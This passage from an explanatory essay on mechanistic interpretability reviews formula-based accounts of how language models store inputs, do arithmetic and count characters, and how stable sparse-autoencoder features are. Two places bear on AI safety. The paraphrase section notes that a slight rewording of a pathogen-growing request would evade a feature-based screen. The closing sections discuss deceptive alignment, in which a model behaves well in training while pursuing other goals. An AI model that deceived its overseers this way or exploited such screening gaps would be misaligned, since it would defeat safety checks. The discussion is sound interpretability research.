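Surprise accounting answers the objection better because it counts unexplained choices. Picking a constant from a thousand candidates because it happens to work adds about 10 bits to the explanation's total surprise, so an estimate with a low total can't depend on many such choices. However, the full count is difficult in practice. ARC has done it only for very small networks and now concentrates on squared error, which is easier to work with.

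ARC also accepts part of the objection. It wants to predict any quantity of interest, not just the loss, and cares more about uses such as estimating rare failures than about understanding for its own sake. It calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". I think that's fair. To make a mechanistic estimate, a researcher has to account for the remainder, whereas they could handcraft a more accurate network without doing so. But a person may not be able to follow the estimate, and it can't always identify a mechanism, since the correct estimate is 100% for both the top-up and midpoint networks.

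## Applying the method to large language models

Researchers cannot yet match sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters, and large language models have billions. Closed-form work on these models therefore covers only parts of the computation, such as how a model stores a sentence, adds two numbers or tracks the length of a line.

### What changes with scale

A researcher can run the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers on all 16.8 million of its inputs. Nobody can check a language model that way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Researchers instead pick a narrow family of inputs, such as sums of two numbers below 100. The share of the behaviour that a formula explains then applies only to that family.

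The target function is also often unknown. Gromov could derive weights for modular addition because the right answer is n + m mod p. Nobody knows a similar formula for predicting the next word of a text, and people's intuitions about the task are a poor guide. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model 1% of the size of GPT-3 already predicts the next token better than people do.

Quantities are also harder to locate in a language model. In Gromov's formula each hidden unit carries one frequency, but a single neuron or attention head in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network approximates a much larger and sparser network by representing many features with the same neurons. A formula for a language model therefore usually describes directions in the activations, and researchers have to find those directions first.

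Facts are the last difficulty. A language model can complete "The capital of France is", but no formula produces "Paris" from "France", so closed-form models may have little to offer for most of what a language model contains. If each of 1,000 names belongs with one of 1,000 others in no particular pattern, each pairing takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits to write down, and no description of them all can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. A complete explanation of a model that stores millions of facts therefore has to be long.

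But the retrieval of facts can still have a short formula. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, use an established description of an MLP as a memory, which leaves out biases:

output = Σ a_n v_n.

Here a_n is the activation of neuron n, which depends on how well the input matches the neuron's incoming weights (its key), and v_n is the list of outgoing weights (its value). The equation is short, but the keys and values are long tables. A researcher could test whether the model retrieves a fact this way and leave the facts in the tables. ARC's surprise accounting also allows a lookup table where nothing shorter exists. So the argument rules out a short explanation of everything a model has memorised, but not a formula for how the model uses its memory. A model could also memorise where a short formula exists, which would be more awkward, and this is roughly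 what Nikankin and colleagues believe about arithmetic.

### A formula for how a model stores its input

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested one formula on many networks. It describes an input as a set of fillers, such as words, each in a role, such as subject or object. The activations that encode the input should then be

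W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where f_i and r_i are the lists of numbers for the i-th filler and its role, W is a table of weights and b is a constant shift.

The product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other, which makes it possible to tell who does what. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). Adding the nouns gives (4, 3) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". Multiplying each noun by its role and then adding the results gives a table with the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) for the first sentence, and (3, 1) and (1, 2) for the second. W then converts the table into a list as long as the network's own.

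McCoy and colleagues chose this form by hand, along with the fillers and roles. They fitted f, r, W and b to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's activations. In the substitution test, they replaced those activations with the formula's output, and the rest of the trained network did all the decoding to produce the answer. Their formula is a weaker kind of closed-form model than Gromov's, which prescribes the network's weights.

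The first tests used small networks of four types, trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the networks gave the right output from the formula's activations at least 97.3% of the time on average in all 12 combinations of network and task, and over 99% in 11 of them. Giving every letter the same role, which discards the order, worked badly for these tasks but well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order does not matter. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbours worked less well than using positions, even though it allows 729 roles instead of 21, so extra free parameters do not explain the success of positions.

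The seven language models were Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. In six of them, the team tested only the activations at the full stop after a list or sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from these activations, then gave it the formula's version of them. The decoder reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", from either version. It reconstructed lists about equally well from both.

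For more complicated sentences, the decoder often did better with the formula's activations than with the real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the formula's activations but only 71% from the real ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model implements the formula's structure imperfectly and that the formula removes the noise. That is plausible, but it also means the formula is not a faithful copy, much like Swaroop's replacements that outperformed networks trained on wrong labels. Because the decoder was new, this experiment does not show that the language models themselves use the structure.

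The team addressed this in GPT-OSS. They fitted a formula for each of its 25 layers and replaced the activations at every input token except the fixed wording of the prompt. The six tasks covered four domains:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- logic, in the form of syllogisms
- computer code, where the model predicts the output of a short Python program
- language, where it turns sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question

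The experiment compared five ways of assigning roles. The best one on every task used task-specific roles and let each token encode itself and all the tokens before it. Under this version, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal, with the largest gap in arithmetic. The baselines included giving every token the same role and letting each token encode only itself. Roles based only on word order came reasonably close to the best version.

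As in other substitution tests, the altered model can have similar accuracy to GPT-OSS without giving the same answers. On syllogisms, where GPT-OSS is right only 76% of the time, the two might agree on only about half of the questions. The formula is also given roles that GPT-OSS has to work out. A hand-written parser supplies them, identifying a letter, for example, as the second item in the list assigned to the variable x.

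The formula does not do the arithmetic either, so the rest of GPT-OSS still has to multiply and add. Each term in the formula's sum contains a single filler, so for 7 + −6 × 3 it can store the three numbers and their places but has no term for the product, −18. The small loss of accuracy suggests that the model can calculate the answer without any partial results it may have stored at the input tokens.

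### Editing one part of the input

To test whether GPT-OSS uses the individual terms, McCoy and colleagues subtracted one filler-role term from the real activations and added another. In −2 + 3 × −4, for example, they replaced the 3 with an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Over 31 types of edit, GPT-OSS gave the predicted answer 90.3% of the time on average. Here are some of them:

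| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Most of these examples are better than the average, so some of the other edits must have done much worse. Still, this is better evidence than the full substitution, because the model is unlikely to give a predicted wrong answer by accident. To change a word or number, it was nearly enough to edit only that token. Moving something to a new role usually required editing later tokens too, which suggests that GPT-OSS spreads information about structure across many positions.

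A formula with a separate entry for every word in every position could pass these tests without combining word and position systematically. To rule this out, the team fitted the formula without certain combinations, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on them. Someone who knew the n letters but not their places would guess the right order with probability 1/n!, or one time in six for three letters. The formula beat this baseline at the full stops in all seven language models, in all the letter networks except the transformers trained to interleave, and in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks.

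The fit failed only for arithmetic. Noise might explain this, but without a successful fit there is little evidence that GPT-OSS combines numbers and positions systematically. Even a successful fit does not identify a single formula, because several other well-known schemes for binding fillers to roles are special cases of this equation, and McCoy and colleagues do not try to distinguish them. They also do not establish how the network produces these activations or how later layers process them.

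### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tried to explain the calculation itself. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, where the models' accuracies were 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. They model the activations for a number a as C·B(a), where C is a fitted table and B(a) contains nine quantities: a itself, plus

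cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The cosines and sines place the number on four circles, and the term a stretches the circles into a kind of helix. Adding numbers then means adding angles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. On the circle with T = 10, 37 is at 7/10 of a turn and 25 is at 5/10. These add up to 1.2 turns, which ends at 2/10 of a turn, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with T = 100, the angles add up to 62/100 of a turn, so the answer is 62.

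To test the formula in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with a different first number, patched in the helix for the original one, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. They compared the helix with the real activations, with the activations reduced to their strongest directions, and with a polynomial in a. These are the best values over all layers, for addition and some other tasks:

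| Task | Real activations | Helix | Strongest directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activations. It does better than the strongest directions, even though those are taken directly from the data. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no such effect. For multiplication by 1.5, the share drops to 66%, so the helix leaves out something that the model uses for other tasks.

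In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 move the two numbers, a and b, to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14–18 then build the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19–27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark wrote a formula for individual neurons, using waves in a, b and a + b. With all but about 1% of the neurons fixed at their averages, the model could still answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of that 1% with the formula's values kept about 75% of that performance, which would be roughly 60% of the prompts.

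Each neuron's formula has 27 fitted numbers and has to predict 10,000 values, one for each sum, so this is real compression. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the two helices with trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this central step in the model. Their evidence supports the claim that GPT-J represents a, b and a + b as the formula describes, but it doesn't show whether the model computes a + b from a and b as a Clock does or by another method, such as the approximate integral in Yip and colleagues' transformer.

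### Addition by many rules of thumb

Nikankin and colleagues studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and reached a different conclusion. They argue that a model answers arithmetic questions with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the logits of suitable answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B raises the logits of answers between 150 and 180. Suppose another does so for answers that end in 8, and a third for answers between 140 and 160. Only 158 fits all three patterns, although no single neuron has calculated it.

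A circuit found in Llama3-8B preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. In the circuit's later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each arithmetic operation. A program matched a neuron to a type of heuristic if the inputs that activated the neuron overlapped sufficiently with those the heuristic predicted. It matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to at least one type.

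Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums that the heuristic applies to by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. Removing neurons from several relevant heuristics together lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number from irrelevant ones. The heuristics therefore contribute to the model's accuracy, mainly on the sums they apply to.

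None of these figures measures how much of the model's behaviour the heuristics explain. The 96% is for a circuit that keeps its trained components, and the 91% is a share of neurons. Unlike Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nikankin and colleagues did not replace the neurons with their descriptions and run the model. Their description also leaves much of the pattern of failures unexplained. Prompts that the model answered wrongly had more relevant heuristic neurons than prompts it answered correctly, and the neurons' support for the correct answer was only slightly weaker.

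The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 follows a pattern with period 10, and a neuron that favours a range of answers can follow part of a wave with a much longer period. The accounts differ mainly on whether these patterns form one coordinated calculation. Comparing both descriptions with the same neurons, value by value, would test this better than another ablation.

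*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises a third account, from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, as two pathways, one for the coarse size of the numbers and one for fine detail. For 48 + 27, the first might narrow the answer to the seventies and the second might supply the final 5. This account fits both the slow and fast waves of the helix and the heuristics for ranges and last digits. Because it is not an equation, it does not assign a share of the behaviour to a formula.

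Later work supports the waves but complicates the rest of the explanation. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary base-10 addition even for months, days and hours. To find the month five months after October, it would compute 10 + 5 = 15 and then convert 15 to March, whereas small transformers do modular addition in one step. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found waves in the number representations of many kinds of language model. But only some choices of data, architecture, tokens and optimizer led to representations that a linear boundary separates properly, so waves alone are weak evidence for a particular mechanism. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that a search in another model family found no activations that control the carried digit in addition, though the search may have missed them.

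### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, comes closer to a complete chain of steps. Much of the text that language models train on has lines of limited width, so a model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives only tokens. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line so far has 42. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line, while "tin" would still fit.

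The model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variance. A linear probe still recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. Removing these six dimensions affects the loss mainly where the next token is a line break. Replacing the activations in them with the average for a different count changed the model's prediction about the line break.

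Attention heads compare this curve with a similar one for the width of earlier lines. A head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters remaining.

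Haiku's late layers represent the number of characters remaining on the line, i, and the length of the next word, j, in nearly perpendicular directions, so the rule "break the line if i − j is negative" becomes a flat boundary. On real text, this boundary has an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranks a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues compared the boundary with the correct line breaks rather than Haiku's predictions, so the AUC measures how well the rule performs the task, not how much of Haiku's behaviour it explains. Part of the error comes from Haiku's predictions of the next word.

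This explanation took researchers a great deal of time. The team first tried probes and patching but made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They succeeded after a more automatic method identified features for the count and the width. Gurnee and colleagues expect the geometric approach to be much harder for concepts that, unlike a character count, nobody knows how to express as a number.

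### Replacement networks under paraphrase

The more automatic methods usually replace part of a model with a learned network that is easier to read. Sparse autoencoders do this for a layer's activations, and transcoders do it for the output of an MLP:

W_dec·φ(W_enc·h + c) + d ≈ MLP(h),

where h is the MLP's input, φ is a ReLU or similar function, and training sets the tables W_enc and W_dec and the constants c and d. The formula is explicit, but nobody derived it from the model's weights, and it usually has thousands of features.

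Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the features survive a change of wording. They took the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase and divided the number of shared features by the number in either list. If 11 of the 20 remain, this overlap is 11/29, or 0.38. These are some of the averages over layers that they found when searching for damaging paraphrases:

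| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

In one example, the most active features for a sentence about growing a pathogen described the biological sense of "culture". After a small change to the wording, the most active features described workplace culture. Anyone screening requests by these features would have blocked the first sentence and let the second through.

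Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the difference between the replacement network and the part of the model it stands for. The bound, δ, limits the difference in any single activation over a continuous region containing the paraphrases' activations. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the typical bound was below 1, about as much as the model's own activations change under such paraphrases. The bound was much larger in later layers. The largest differences found by actual attacks grew as well, so the verifier's weakness doesn't fully explain the increase.

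Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's bounds as part of the loss lowered the certified bound by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. But of the top 20 features, the verifier could guarantee only 2 or 3 a place in the list under every perturbation in the region. This is a lower bound, so more may stay in practice.

Even a faithful replacement network can lose features when a prompt is paraphrased. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that swapped in a single synonym, and a faithful replacement should change when the model does. Some features also respond to one particular word, so they should disappear when that word is removed. The overlap scores therefore show that the readings are unstable, but the certified differences are better evidence about faithfulness.

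Each certificate covers one layer. Ladner and Althoff build a separate region for each layer from observed activations, because the verifier cannot yet propagate a set of inputs through the whole model. Doing so would also introduce the structureless noise that loosens the bounds in compact proofs.

### Training models that are easier to describe

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI trained models to be simple from the start instead of fitting a simpler network to a finished model. Their training procedure sets all but the largest weights to zero after every step, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks. At the same loss, the circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models.

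One task is to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit is almost a closed-form model already, because a person could write out all the steps with their weights.

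A second circuit determines whether a list is nested and so needs two closing brackets. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, which is strong evidence for the explanation. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

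*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers can be understood individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the OpenAI team does not expect them ever to match the most capable models. To learn about existing models, the team trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one. When the team changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example, with colons in code, worked less well. These are early results from four-layer models.

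### Full reverse engineering or useful parts?

Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, which develops interventions and judges them on measurable safety-related tasks. Both approaches can use the results above.

One argument for the ambitious approach is that networks can use methods people would not think of. A search for the way people add on a clock face would not have found the waves that a network uses for modular addition. Sharkey and colleagues argue that researchers therefore have to take networks apart and find out what the pieces do, as well as look for familiar concepts. A partial explanation may also leave out the behaviour that matters most. Barez and colleagues warn that standard safety training and adversarial testing do not reliably deal with deceptive alignment,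 where a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. An explanation that covers 90% of a model's ordinary behaviour offers little reassurance if the model misbehaves once in a million cases.

Supporters of the pragmatic approach can reply that complete accounts barely exist even for tiny networks, while models keep getting larger. The OpenAI team, which sympathizes with the ambitious goal, concedes that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, years of work could produce accurate descriptions too long for anyone to use. Partial knowledge is already useful, since McCoy and colleagues can change a model's answer in a chosen way without knowing how the model calculates it. It is also easier to check how often such changes succeed than to check a claim that someone understands the model.

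How much of a model an explanation must cover depends on its purpose. A partial formula may be enough for steering a model or detecting a known problem, provided that someone tests it on the inputs where it will be used. Ruling out unknown problems requires an account of what the formula leaves out, and a good score on a practical task cannot provide that. Sharkey and colleagues include both aims in their definition of understanding, which is using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals.

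As a compromise, the OpenAI team proposes training a sparse model to match a frontier model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those that involve deception or refusal. This would take far less computation than explaining the whole model and could still give a detailed account where it matters most. However, it depends on choosing the right inputs, and a model might first behave deceptively in a situation that nobody thought to include.
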